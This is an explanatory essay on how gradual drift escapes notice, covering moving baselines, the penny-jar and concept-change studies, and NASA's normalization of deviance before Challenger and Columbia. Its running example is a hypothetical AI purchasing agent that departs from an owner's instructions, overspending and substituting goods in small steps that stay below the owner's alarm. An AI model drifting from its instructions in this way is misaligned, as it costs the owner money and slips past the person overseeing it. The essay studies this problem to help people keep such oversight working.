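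They then applied their moving baseline to climate projections for a high-emissions future. The United States grows much hotter over this century compared with a 1981–2010 baseline, but with the moving baseline, a typical year is only slightly warmer than people expect, and about a quarter of years seem cool.

Something similar happens with recorded temperatures. The year 2024 was the hottest ever measured and the first to exceed the preindustrial average by more than 1.5 °C. But *By how much do annual global temperatures deviate from evolving climatological averages?*, a chart from the European weather forecasting center ECMWF, compares each year with a smoothed average that moves with the climate. By that measure, 1878 was more unusual for its time, at 0.33 °C above average, than 2024, at 0.23 °C above, even though 2024 was far hotter.

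### The arithmetic of a moving baseline

A simple model shows how a baseline that follows events can hide a steady rise. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured these numbers in real owners. Let x(t) be what the agent spends in month t, and b(t) what the owner regards as a normal month once that bill has arrived. After each bill, the owner moves their idea of normal part of the way toward the new figure:

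b(t) = b(t−1) + a[x(t) − b(t−1)]

Each month, the owner's idea of a normal bill moves a fraction a of the way toward the latest bill, where a is between 0 and 1. If a is 1, normal is last month's bill. If a is 0, the owner has a fixed baseline, a recorded starting figure that stays the same. Here a is 0.25, so the owner's idea of normal moves a quarter of the way each month.

The owner reacts to the gap x(t) − b(t−1), or how far a new bill exceeds what seemed normal before it came. Suppose they question any bill where the gap is more than $100. Spending starts at $1,000, which is also the owner's first baseline, and rises by d = $20 a month.

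Each month the rise adds $20 to the gap, but the owner's adjustment has just removed a quarter of the previous gap:

next gap = (1 − a) × current gap + d

The gap therefore grows from $20 to $35, then to about $46, and more slowly each month. It levels off when the quarter that the adjustment removes equals the $20 that the rise adds. This happens at d/a, or $80, so the gap never reaches the $100 that would trigger the owner's alarm.

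| Month | Spending | Gap from the moving baseline | Excess over the fixed $1,000 | Total excess so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,020 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| 3 | $1,060 | $46 | $60 | $120 |
| 6 | $1,120 | $66 | $120 | $420 |
| 12 | $1,240 | $77 | $240 | $1,560 |
| 24 | $1,480 | $80 | $480 | $6,000 |
| 36 | $1,720 | $80 | $720 | $13,320 |

With a fixed baseline of $1,000, the same $100 alarm would have gone off in month 6. With the moving baseline, no bill in three years is more than $80 above the baseline, so the alarm never goes off. By then the owner is spending $1,720 a month and has paid $13,320 more in total than if spending had stayed at $1,000.

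An alarm set at a gap of T never sounds if an agent's spending rises by less than a × T a month, which is $25 here, however long the rise continues. A rise of $30 a month would set it off in month 7. Lowering T or making the baseline adjust more slowly reduces the monthly rise that can go undetected, but only a fixed baseline brings it to zero.

The $80 gap equals four months' rise in spending, so once the gap has settled, the owner is in effect comparing each bill with the one from four months before. Any baseline that is a weighted average of past figures lags in the same way. With a steady rise, the gap settles at the monthly rise multiplied by the average age of the figures. Moore and colleagues' baseline leaves out the latest year and anything more than eight years old, but it also lags behind steady warming.

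If the agent instead added $240 to the bill all at once and kept it there, the gap would be $240 in the first month, then $180, $135 and $101. The alarm would sound in each of those four months and then stop, though the bill would still be $1,240. An owner who waited until the fifth month to deal with the increase would no longer see it as a problem, much as people in Moore and colleagues' data stopped commenting on the cold.

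Real bills also vary. If the gap had settled at $80, a bill $25 above the trend would trip the alarm. This gives the owner a chance to notice the drift that the smooth model doesn't, but they would probably look for something odd about that month. They would easily find the extra $25, and after the next bill, things would seem back to normal.

### Last month's bill and the new manager

An owner who compares each bill with last month's is the closest match to personal amnesia. In the model, a is then 1 and the gap stays at $20. The match isn't exact, because this owner may remember January's bill if asked. But they don't use it for comparison, so the result is the same as if they had forgotten it.

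The equivalent of generational amnesia here is a new manager taking over the account. Suppose the manager arrives in month 18, when the bill is $1,360, and reasonably takes that as normal. Even if the manager writes the figure down and never changes it, the $100 alarm won't go off until month 24. By then spending is $480 above where it started, but the manager will look for the cause of a $120 rise.

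A series of careful managers can miss the drift altogether. If the monthly bill rose by $8 each month and a new manager took over every year, each would see a rise of $96 at most. After five years the bill would be $480 higher, and no manager would have had reason to query it. Pauly made the same argument about fish stocks. This can happen even if everyone has a good memory, as long as the starting figure isn't passed on.

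The formula covers only drift in amount, but a new manager also inherits the contents of the basket. As the large fish declined, the fishers of Arraial do Cabo slowly turned to species that earlier fishers had ignored or used only as bait, and these are now their main catch. A beginner there would regard them as the normal catch. Likewise, a manager who has only ever seen partly recycled paper from the national chain would take it for the firm's usual paper, and might even tell the agent to keep buying it.

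## Do standards slip when wrongdoing grows gradually?

A manager who mistakes partly recycled paper for the firm's usual paper is wrong about the past. An owner could remember the past perfectly and still object less than they once would have, because their standard for what counts as wrong has shifted. The best-known claim of this kind is the slippery-slope effect. For an owner checking an agent's orders, it would mean accepting wrongdoing rather than committing it.

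### The penny-jar experiments

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, considered an auditor whose client's accounts are clean for three years and break the law in the fourth. The auditor would probably refuse to sign the fourth year's accounts. Gino and Bazerman expected the auditor to be much less likely to refuse if the client had stretched the rules a little further each year, even if the fourth year's accounts were just as bad. One reason they gave is that people compare what they see with what they approved last time, so anything close to it seems acceptable.

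In the first study, 76 people, most of them students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies. Each photograph came with an estimate of how much money was in the jar, and participants could approve or reject it. To approve it, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the true value. The jar always held about $10. For half the people, the estimates were correct for ten rounds and jumped to $14 in round 11. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same $14 estimates, the group that had seen the gradual rise approved 52 percent of them and the other group approved 24 percent.

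Approvers earned 4 percent of any estimate they approved and nothing for one they rejected, so approving a $14 estimate paid 56 cents. The computer had a one-in-ten chance of checking each estimate, and an approver lost $5 if it found that an approved estimate was off by more than 10 percent. The average penalty for approving a bad estimate was therefore 50 cents, so someone who knew the jar held $10 could sign a false statement approving $14 and, on average, break even or come out a few cents ahead. Gino and Bazerman designed the scheme to resemble the position of auditors, who want to please their clients but face a heavy penalty if caught allowing serious cheating.

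Three more studies changed the task or the pay. In the second study, people approved estimates for 12 rounds and then made their own. In the third, some approvers got a flat fee whatever they decided. In the fourth, approvers earned $1 for each correct verdict, so they lost money by approving a $14 estimate.

| Study | People | What approvers earned | Approved after a slow rise | Approved after a jump |
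|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | A share of each approved estimate | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (rounds 11 and 12 only) | 74 | A share of each approved estimate | 43% | 12% |
| 3 | 73 | A share of each approved estimate | 56% | 32% |
| 3 | 75 | A flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct verdict | 19% | 3% |

The slow group approved more in every row. The gap was 24 to 31 percentage points when approving earned money, and about 15 when it didn't.

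Oddly, approval in the slow group rose from 26 percent in round 11 of the first study to 61 percent in round 12, though the estimate was only a cent lower. The second and third studies show a similar rise. Gino and Bazerman suggest that people may have become less sensitive as the violations went on. That could explain the rise in the group whose estimates had just jumped by $4, but the slow group's estimate had gone up by only about 40 cents in round 11, as it had in earlier rounds. Perhaps the jar looked emptier in that round's photograph. The analysis covers only rounds 11 to 16, so it doesn't show when the slow group began to have doubts.

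### A lower standard or a wrong value

A more mundane explanation also fits these results. Before the experiment, the approvers saw three jars with the true amounts, from $9.75 to $11.25, but after that nobody told them what a jar held. Someone who has watched the estimates climb from $10 to $14 may come to think that the jar holds more than it does, and then $14 looks less wrong. They would still be as strict about an estimate they knew to be 40 percent too high, so their standard hasn't changed.

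In the second study, people's own estimates averaged $11.14 in the slow group and $10.23 in the other group, so seeing the slow series had given people a wrong idea of the value. But the slow group's average was still too low to justify a $14 estimate, which the rules allowed only if the jar held at least $12.73.

A minority of the slow group may really have been fooled, even if the group's average doesn't show it. The group's estimates had a standard deviation of $1.32. If the estimates followed a bell curve, about 11 percent of the group would have put the jar at $12.73 or more and could have approved $14 in good faith, compared with almost nobody in the other group. This rough calculation is fairly close to the results of the fourth study, where 19 percent of the slow group's verdicts and 3 percent of the other group's were approvals.

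The fourth study seems better explained by people misjudging the pennies than by tolerance of wrongdoing. Approving an estimate only meant calling it accurate, and anyone who did so lost a dollar. Gino and Bazerman nevertheless count the study as support for the slippery slope, because the effect persisted when they paid people to catch fraud.

In the third study, Gino and Bazerman looked for signs that people were failing to notice an ethical problem. After the rounds, approvers completed word fragments such as "F R _ _ _", which could become "fraud" or "fresh". Those who had seen the jump produced an average of 1.34 words related to unethical behavior, against 0.96 in the slow group. The slow group also decided faster, in 5.6 seconds against 7.4. The researchers took this as evidence that a slow decline keeps people from thinking about ethics. But approvers who honestly thought the estimates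 were roughly right would also have had no reason to think about fraud or to hesitate.

The approvers also may not have seen a high estimate as a moral matter. To check, Gino and Bazerman asked 36 other people to rate some of the estimates, and those who thought an estimate less accurate also rated it less ethical. But these raters had heard that the estimators earned money for accuracy, in which case someone who says $14 is probably just bad at guessing. In the main experiment, estimators earned more for higher estimates, which gave them a motive to cheat.

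An owner with a ledger can see what the agent paid but may not know what the goods are worth. If the agent pays a little more for coffee every month and the owner never buys any elsewhere, the agent's purchases become the owner's main evidence of what coffee costs. The owner might then approve a price they would have rejected in January, without becoming more lenient about overpaying.

### The failed replication

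In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims." He posted this on Many Co-Authors' web page *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, where Gino's co-authors can comment on their joint work. He said he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and the replication did not confirm the original result.

His statement doesn't give the number of people or the approval rates. FORRT's *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, a list of papers from that journal and attempts to replicate them, includes one failed replication of the 2009 paper and no successful one. FORRT's *Studies published in the 2020s* lists a 2025 report by Fong and colleagues, "Replication of Gino and Bazerman (2009, Study 1)", which is presumably the same attempt. If so, the study that failed to replicate was the one with 52 and 24 percent.

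Bazerman also said on the page that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies, that he had never had access to the raw data, and that he didn't have what he needed to reproduce the published results.

The failed replication is separate from the fraud accusations against Gino. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) wrote that they had found evidence of fraud in four papers she co-wrote. The penny-jar paper was not one of them, and Gino has denied committing fraud. A failed replication isn't evidence of fraud, since honest studies of 76 people often fail to replicate.

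One failure doesn't prove that slow decline has no effect on people who check others' work. But the other three studies can't replace the first, because they used almost the same procedure and came from the same team. Anyone who claims that owners will approve an agent's overspending because it grew slowly needs other evidence.

### Gradual steps into one's own wrongdoing

Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, summarize two projects that studied people who do the cheating themselves. In one, Welsh and colleagues (2015) gave people a series of chances to cheat. The reward or opportunity for cheating grew gradually for some people and all at once for others. Everyone faced the same temptation at the last chance, but those who had reached it gradually cheated most. They had also made more excuses for themselves, as measured just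 before that last chance. The effect was weaker when the researchers first had people think about an outcome they wanted to avoid and how to avoid it.

In 2016, Garrett and colleagues offered temptations in random order, and people's lies still grew over the session. Activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, fell as people told more lies, as if they were getting used to it.

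Reeck and Ariely ran a similar experiment but kept the temptation constant. They showed 36 students a box of dots for one second at a time and asked which half held more. The students earned half a cent for answering "left" and 5 cents for "right", whether or not they were correct. When there were more dots on the left, they answered "right" 51 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent in a practice round without pay. Nineteen of the 36 eventually stopped giving the lower-paying answer at all, somewhere between the third trial and the 89th.

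These 19 also answered faster after they switched, which Reeck and Ariely read as a sign that the participants were no longer weighing right and wrong. Practice may explain part of the speedup, since people usually get faster at a repetitive task. The temptation never grew, so the experiment shows what repetition can do but doesn't quite test the slippery slope. Reeck and Ariely also report that gradual change makes a switch to constant cheating more likely, but that finding comes from a reanalysis of published data, not a new test.

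*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), by Nils Köbis and colleagues, reports the reverse for bribery. In its four studies, severe bribery was more common when people could offer a severe bribe straight away than when they came to it after smaller acts of corruption. In the Association for Psychological Science's *When a ‘Golden Opportunity’ to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, Köbis suggested that people making decisions in quick succession may be reluctant to act corruptly repeatedly, and would rather take a large benefit once.

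The two sets of results can both be true, because Welsh and colleagues measured how much people cheated at the end of a series, while Köbis and colleagues measured how many people took one serious step. Small acts may make the next small act easier while also using up a person's willingness to be corrupt. Still, anyone who expects wrongdoing to spread more easily in small steps has to explain why bribery didn't in the study by Köbis and colleagues.

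Both sets of experiments are about people with something to gain, not bystanders, so they apply to the owner only if the owner benefits, for instance if the agent starts saving money by cheating a supplier. They could also apply to an employee who puts private purchases through the agent. They can't show whether the agent's own conduct would get worse in the same way, because the proposed explanations, guilt and the need for excuses, are about people.

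### When wrong things become common

The studies above varied how fast wrongdoing grows. Researchers studying prevalence-induced concept change instead vary how common it is, to see whether people's categories widen or narrow in response. Levari and colleagues (2018) named the effect in *Prevalence induced concept change*.

Their simplest task used 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue. People saw them one at a time and said whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots always came from the blue end of the range. For another, the share of blue dots gradually fell from half to 6 percent. By the end, people in the second group were calling dots blue that they had called purple at the start.

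The same thing happened with less trivial judgments. In one experiment, people looked at computer-generated faces and said which were threatening. As threatening faces became rare, people began to see threat in neutral ones. In another, people decided, as an ethics board would, which research proposals scientists should be allowed to carry out. As unethical proposals became rare, people started to reject harmless ones they would have let through earlier.

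An agent whose spending drifts is the opposite case, because departures from the owner's instructions become more common. Levari and colleagues tested this direction too, and found that when blue dots became more common, people narrowed their idea of blue and rejected dots they had previously accepted as blue.

Levari and colleagues explain the change by noting that people judge a new case partly against others they are seeing or have seen. When most behavior becomes less aggressive, a mildly aggressive act stands out more, so people call more acts aggressive and miss some of the improvement. If an owner came to count fewer purchases as improper while an agent's spending got worse, the owner would miss some of the decline.

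An owner's standards could slip if they judge each order against recent ones. Suppose each order gets a score from 0 to 100 for how far it departs from the owner's instructions, with small departures averaging 25 and large ones 75. In January, one order in ten is a large departure and the rest are small, so the average score is 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 75 = 30. By December, six in ten are large, and the average is 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 75 = 55. An owner who objects only to orders that score above the recent average would reject an order with a score of 40 in January and accept it in December. Real people probably don't follow the average this closely, and nobody has measured such scores for an AI agent's purchases.

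The model also shows why the change doesn't have to be slow. If the agent had switched overnight to six large departures in ten, the average would have reached 55 as soon as the older orders stopped counting as recent. Levari and colleagues found the same in the laboratory, where people's idea of blue also widened when blue dots suddenly became rare. The effect therefore depends on how common something is. Speed still matters, because an owner would be more likely to notice an overnight switch and could object before getting used to it.

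People still came to count a wider range of colors as blue when the researchers told them that blue dots would become rarer, and when the researchers instructed them to stay consistent and paid them for it. This would fit a change in how the dots looked to people. Someone who sees a dot as blue can't correct the answer just by trying to be honest.

Flexible categories can be useful. Levari and colleagues give the example of a shopper who should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones become scarce. In *How Social Identity Shapes Concept Expansion*, Albrecht, Spektor and Le Mens describe the widening of categories as adaptive. An owner may want the agent to interpret "local" more broadly in a winter when half the local suppliers are shut. But flexibility is a problem when the owner meant the category to stay the same.

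These experiments only partly match the owner's case. The evidence that people narrow a category when examples of it become more common comes from judging the color of dots. In the ethics task, unethical proposals became rarer and people became stricter. It would be surprising if moral judgments could only become stricter, but the task did not show that people grow lenient when unethical requests become common. The effect also concerns borderline cases, so if the agent bought a sofa instead of coffee, the owner would presumably object however many substitutions had come before.

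### Who changes their categories

Other research groups have also found this effect. *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, by Ammalainen and Eppinger, describes a 2022 study by Devine and colleagues in which people judged body size. When they saw fewer overweight bodies, they began to call some average bodies overweight. This matters because people may judge themselves by the same standard, and the mix of bodies they see in the media is very different from the mix in the street.

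A year later, Devine and colleagues found that older adults changed their categories less than younger adults did, in both simple visual judgments and ethical ones. This may be partly because older adults were more inclined to repeat their previous answers. That would make them steadier in this task but not necessarily better judges, since a person who keeps giving the same answer will also be slow to respond to a real change.

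In a 2026 paper, Ammalainen and Eppinger examined whether confidence was involved. They had 81 people sort fictional characters into two types, Bouba and Kiki. Boubas made up half the characters in all 16 blocks of trials for one group, but their share fell to 10 percent after the fourth block for the other. People who had been more confident before the change were less likely to mistake a Kiki for a Bouba afterwards.

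In the experiments on change blindness, people who had missed a change felt as sure as anyone else. The newer finding is compatible with this because it concerns confidence about where a category ends, rather than confidence that nothing has changed. An owner could be quite sure that "recycled" means at least 80 percent recycled and still not know what the agent has been buying. The newer finding is also only a correlation, and the more confident people may have learned the two types better.

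Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, asked whether an AI model would do the same. They trained a standard sequence-learning model on categories whose frequencies changed. People put more of the ambiguous cases into the category that had become rare, but the model put more into the one that had become common. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that simple sequence learning may not be enough to produce the human pattern, which probably also requires something like sensitivity to context. They also note that some findings in people suggest the effect depends on the social setting.

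If a firm used a model like this to sort an agent's orders, the model would flag more of the doubtful ones as improper orders became common, whereas a human reviewer would tend to let more of them through. When improper orders were rare, as they are when drift begins, the model would lean toward calling doubtful orders proper. However, these results come from one simple model in one kind of task, and a language model that reads the owner's instructions again for each order might behave differently.

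### Seeing the same wrongdoing again

After its first order from the national chain, the design firm's agent kept ordering from it, so the owner sees the same departure every month, even when nothing gets worse. There is decent evidence that repetition alone weakens an objection, though only slightly.

In 2021, Pillai, Fazio and Effron sent news headlines to people's phones for 15 days, in a study reported in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*. Many described corporate wrongdoing that had never happened, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. Some headlines arrived once and others every day. On the 16th day, 607 people rated both the headlines they had received and new ones, on a scale where 100 meant extremely unethical.

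The repeated wrongdoings scored 79.40 and the new ones 80.85. The difference is statistically reliable but tiny, about half the size of the laboratory effect for the same kind of headline. But laboratory participants had read the headlines repeatedly within minutes, while these people were at work or out shopping, sometimes with days between messages, so it was not obvious that there would be any effect.

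Each repetition mattered less than the one before. In the best-fitting statistical model, every doubling of the number of times people had seen a headline lowered its rating by about half a point, so someone who saw it 16 times would rate it roughly two points lower than someone who saw it once.

People also felt less angry about the repeated headlines, and this accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. A smaller part was associated with seeing the behavior as less unusual. Pillai and colleagues point out that this kind of analysis can't prove that the loss of anger caused the milder judgments. People also found the repeated headlines more believable, rating them 51 out of 100 for truth on average, compared with 47 for the new ones, although all of them were false.

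An owner who gets the same notice about the national chain every month may therefore be surer that it is happening and a little less bothered by it. This can happen even when the wrongdoing isn't growing and the owner has the facts right. NASA's managers also saw damage to the same seals on flight after flight, although their response depended on the organization's procedures as well as individual feelings.

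A shift of two points out of 100 would not turn an objection into approval. But if the owner was already close to letting the purchase go, being slightly less annoyed might decide whether they spend an afternoon rewriting the agent's instructions. However, the headlines were about strangers, and people may stay angry longer when the money is their own.

### Where an owner's standard could slip

Most of these experiments used students or paid volunteers making quick decisions, whereas real frauds can run for months or years. An owner reviewing an agent also has different motives from the approvers in the first penny-jar study, because those approvers earned money by saying yes and the owner pays for every order they let through. An employee who looks after the agent and would have to explain any problem to the boss is the closest match to those approvers.

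Several research groups have found that people redraw categories when the mix of cases changes, so the best-supported way for an owner's standard to slip is a change in what they count as a departure from the instructions. This would affect loose instructions most. "Similar coffee" leaves many orders borderline, and after a year of substitutions the owner may accept some that they would have queried at first. If the instruction names one coffee, the category has little room to shift.

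When the amount an agent spends drifts, it is hard to tell whether the owner's category or their baseline has moved. An owner who no longer calls a $1,200 month expensive may have a new idea of "expensive", or may be comparing it with recent bills, and the arithmetic is nearly the same either way. The two are easier to tell apart when the drift is in what the agent buys. An owner who remembers the local mill's paper, knows that the new paper is only partly recycled, and now says it is close enough has probably changed their idea of what is acceptable, because they have not forgotten the original.

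That owner may also have changed their mind for a good reason, perhaps because the new paper jams less often. One way to check is to show someone else the original instructions and the latest order, without the eleven months in between. If that person objects and the owner can't say what the firm gained from the change, their standard has probably slipped.

There is much less evidence for the popular idea that people will approve almost anything if it gets worse slowly enough. The main experiment testing it on people who check others' work failed to replicate, and studies of people's own cheating have mixed results on whether small steps lead to serious wrongdoing. An owner who would refuse a $1,240 bill in January might well refuse it in December after a gradual rise, provided they know the agreed figure was $1,000.

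## Normalization of deviance: when people see the change and accept it

An owner can know the agreed figure, see that spending has passed it, and still accept it. NASA did something similar with the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, as the official inquiry documented in unusual detail. Engineers examined the seals after almost every flight and measured the damage to a thousandth of an inch, and managers then approved the next launch. On January 28, 1986, a joint in Challenger's right booster leaked, and all seven people aboard died.

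### From no damage to acceptable damage

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings, a main one and a backup, sealed each joint between cases, and putty shielded them from the heat. The original standard allowed no damage to the rings. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) found that neither NASA nor Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas even to touch the rings.

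In a 1977 test, Thiokol filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The pressure should have squeezed the joint shut, but opened it by up to 0.052 inch. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, the NASA center that managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design as it was would be "unacceptable". He drafted two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed and sent in 1978 and 1979. The Commission found no reply to either. Thiokol didn't think the gap would cause serious trouble, and the basic design didn't change.

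The backup ring was supposed to hold if the main ring failed, but if the joint opened, the backup might have nothing to press against. By December 1982, Marshall's managers had accepted that the backup might not work once the motor passed 40 percent of its maximum pressure. They reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA required such systems to survive a failure, but a headquarters official waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers told the Commission they had still expected the backup to work in all but the worst cases.

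By then the rings had already come back damaged once, from the shuttle's second mission in November 1981, when hot gas eroded a main ring to a depth of 0.053 inch. Thiokol's engineers traced the damage to small holes in the putty, which focused the gas into a jet. They calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber, and found in the laboratory that a ring missing 0.095 inch still sealed.

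After two more main rings were damaged in February 1984, this calculation became the official reason for flying. Managers approved the next launch "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The limit had gone from zero to 0.090 inch, only about 5 percent below the deepest damage the laboratory test had covered.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
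| November 1981 | 0.053 inch gone from a main ring | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Two main rings damaged | Accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inch |
| January 1985 | Soot past several main rings, and the first heat damage to a backup | Called the risk acceptable |
| April 1985 | 0.171 inch gone from a main ring that never sealed, and 0.032 inch from its backup | Put a formal constraint on launches, then waived it |

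The January 1985 launch was the coldest so far, with the joints at 53 °F. Hot gas got past main rings, and the grease behind them was "blackened just like coal", as the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly put it. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely and that the next flight might have them too, but concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". An 18-page briefing at Marshall covered all this. The version shown at headquarters nine days later was a one-page chart that didn't mention temperature.

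The April 1985 damage exceeded even the new limit. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, said the 0.090-inch maximum applied only to rings that sealed, and this ring, in a nozzle joint, had never sealed. The proposed remedy was a stronger leak check, the air-pressure test technicians ran on the rings before launch. At 100 pounds per square inch, the putty could hide a bad seal, so they raised the pressure to 200. But engineers at Thiokol and Marshall knew that higher pressure blew more holes in the putty, and that hot gas reached the rings through those holes. As the pressure of the nozzle check rose from 50 to 100 and then to 200, the share of flights with damaged nozzle rings rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and then to 88 percent.

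Mulloy's constraint meant that the shuttle could not fly until someone fixed the problem or showed it was safe, but he waived it for each of the next six flights. In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem, although the new seal wasn't ready. The engineer who proposed closing it told the Commission he did it "because I was asked to do it". Five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

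On the evening of January 27, with a freezing night in the forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53 °F. A senior Marshall official said he was "appalled" but wouldn't launch against the company's advice. According to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol's managers then left the conference call for about half an hour, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. Boisjoly testified that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove it wasn't. They didn't have the data to prove it. The joints were at 31 °F at launch.

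Before the Challenger accident, the slow drift was mainly in what managers would accept. The measurements don't quite fit the common description of O-ring damage creeping upward. In the joints between cases, the kind that failed on Challenger, the first erosion, found in 1981, was the deepest ever measured. After that, damage became more frequent and the gas got further in. The last launch was a sudden change, 22 degrees colder than any before it.

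### What the engineers saw and what they missed

The people who made these decisions had the measurements in front of them, so change blindness doesn't explain the decisions. A forgotten baseline doesn't explain them either. Mulloy told the Commission that when he took over in late 1982, nobody anticipated any erosion, and he agreed that its appearance had been a bad sign.

They did miss a pattern, however. On the eve of the launch, managers looked only at the flights with damaged rings, whose temperatures ranged from 53 to 75 °F and suggested no trend. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage and found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66 °F or above, and on all four at 63 °F or below. (These figures cover only the joints between cases.) Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison, though both had the information to do so at any time.

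In early 1985, Thiokol had also tested how quickly the rubber springs back when a joint opens. At 100 °F the ring stayed in contact with the metal, and at 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50 °F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

Managers knowingly tolerated the erosion, but they also failed to make the comparison that would have shown when it was most likely. The two failures probably reinforced each other, since people who have already decided that a problem is acceptable have less reason to study it.

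### Vaughan's three causes

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had studied corporate misconduct, and early press coverage led her to expect some at NASA. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she drew on 160 interviews from the official inquiry, others of her own, and 122,000 pages of NASA material. She reached a different conclusion in her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*. In *System Effects*, a later chapter that also covers the loss of the shuttle Columbia, she divides the explanation into three parts.

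One factor is the culture of the people who assessed the boosters. "Normalization of deviance" refers to their pattern of decisions. Many parts of the shuttle had problems on every mission, so a fault wasn't alarming in itself. Several flights without ring damage might follow one with it, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. The cold of January 1985 seemed too unusual to happen again. Later, damage was so frequent that it seemed normal for the joint. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

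The second part is production pressure. NASA needed money from Congress every year, and keeping to its schedule helped secure it. Managers did stop flights for clear threats to the shuttle, for example to repair a cracked fuel duct, but they felt they couldn't hold up the schedule for a thorough study of a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Vaughan doesn't claim that they knowingly traded lives for punctuality.

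Vaughan calls the remaining part structural secrecy. Senior officials relied on the booster engineers for information, and each level of review built on the conclusions of the one below. The seriousness of the problem could get lost on the way up without anyone hiding it, as it did when 18 pages became one chart. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for funding and couldn't run their own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but didn't visit often.

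Many people at the agency knew about the O-ring problem, but those with the most at stake seem to have known little about it. Vaughan writes that everyone there knew about the problem and its history, so the question is how they defined the risk. This overstates how many people knew. The Commission found that three senior officials involved in the launch didn't know about Mulloy's constraint or his six waivers, and the head of the astronaut office called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". Headquarters did, however, get a detailed history of the damage in August 1985, along with the advice that it was safe to keep flying.

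Vaughan also rejects deliberate rule-breaking as the explanation. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her book, she found that nobody broke rules or knowingly gambled with lives. NASA's staff had completed the required analyses and signatures, which convinced them that they had done everything possible for safety. Even waiving a requirement was an official procedure.

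The Commission's findings support the second half of this claim better than the first. NASA's rules required Marshall to report a launch constraint to the next level of management, and Marshall didn't. Still, one unreported constraint doesn't explain five years of approvals. Most of those decisions went through the proper channels, and stricter enforcement would have stopped almost none of them.

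### Foam strikes on Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on February 1, 2003, as it returned to Earth. A piece of insulating foam from its fuel tank had hit its wing during the launch. The shuttle's designers had ruled out debris from the critical part of the tank and built the heat-resistant tiles to withstand only the slightest impact. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how NASA came to accept much worse impacts.

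After Columbia's first flight, in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had trouble clearing the shuttle to fly if they had known to expect so much debris. Over the life of the program, shuttles came back with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. As they kept landing safely, NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance job. It classed foam strikes as "in-family", meaning within the range of what it had seen before.

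Some of the largest pieces came from a foam ramp near the struts that joined the shuttle to the tank. The board confirmed seven losses from the left-hand ramp on the 72 flights with good enough pictures. After the first, in 1983, NASA opened a formal anomaly, which it had to resolve before the next launch. It closed the anomaly once technicians had repaired the tiles, though the records show no attempt to stop the foam from coming off. After another loss in 1992, one office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another decided it wasn't a safety issue.

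In October 2002, a piece of the ramp hit one of the boosters. Managers had opened an anomaly for every earlier loss they knew of, but this time they declined to. They asked for a study of the cause, and its deadline slipped until after Columbia's next mission, which launched on January 16, 2003.

The board compared NASA's experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold ever larger departures from the design. When a strike did no serious harm, NASA took it as evidence that the next one of that size would be safe. The board also noted that the shuttle's budget and workforce had shrunk by more than 40 percent in a decade, but found no straightforward answer to whether budget limits had made the shuttle unsafe.

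Foam differs from the O-rings in two ways. The board found no trail of increasingly worried memos like the one booster engineers left before Challenger. NASA also hadn't noticed two of the seven ramp losses until the board made it review the pictures again, so people missed part of this evidence.

Columbia is also weaker confirmation of Vaughan's theory than it looks, because the board's comparison of the two accidents wasn't independent of her. According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she largely wrote that chapter of the board's report. The counts of strikes and the decisions about them come from NASA's own records, so they don't depend on her interpretation.

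### How a lucky escape becomes evidence of safety

Both histories include many near misses, in which only luck prevented a failure. People could draw opposite lessons from the same near miss. After the main ring never sealed in April 1985, they could conclude that the joint was dangerous or that the backup worked.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested what lesson people draw from near misses. They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or a failure. People rated the near-miss manager about as well as the successful one, and both much better than the one whose mission failed, so they were mostly rating the manager's luck.

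In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data on how often a failure occurred, but told only some of them about earlier near misses. Those who knew about the near misses chose the riskier option more often. The danger felt smaller to them, even if they didn't think the failure had become less likely. This may be why repeating the official probability does little to make people more careful.

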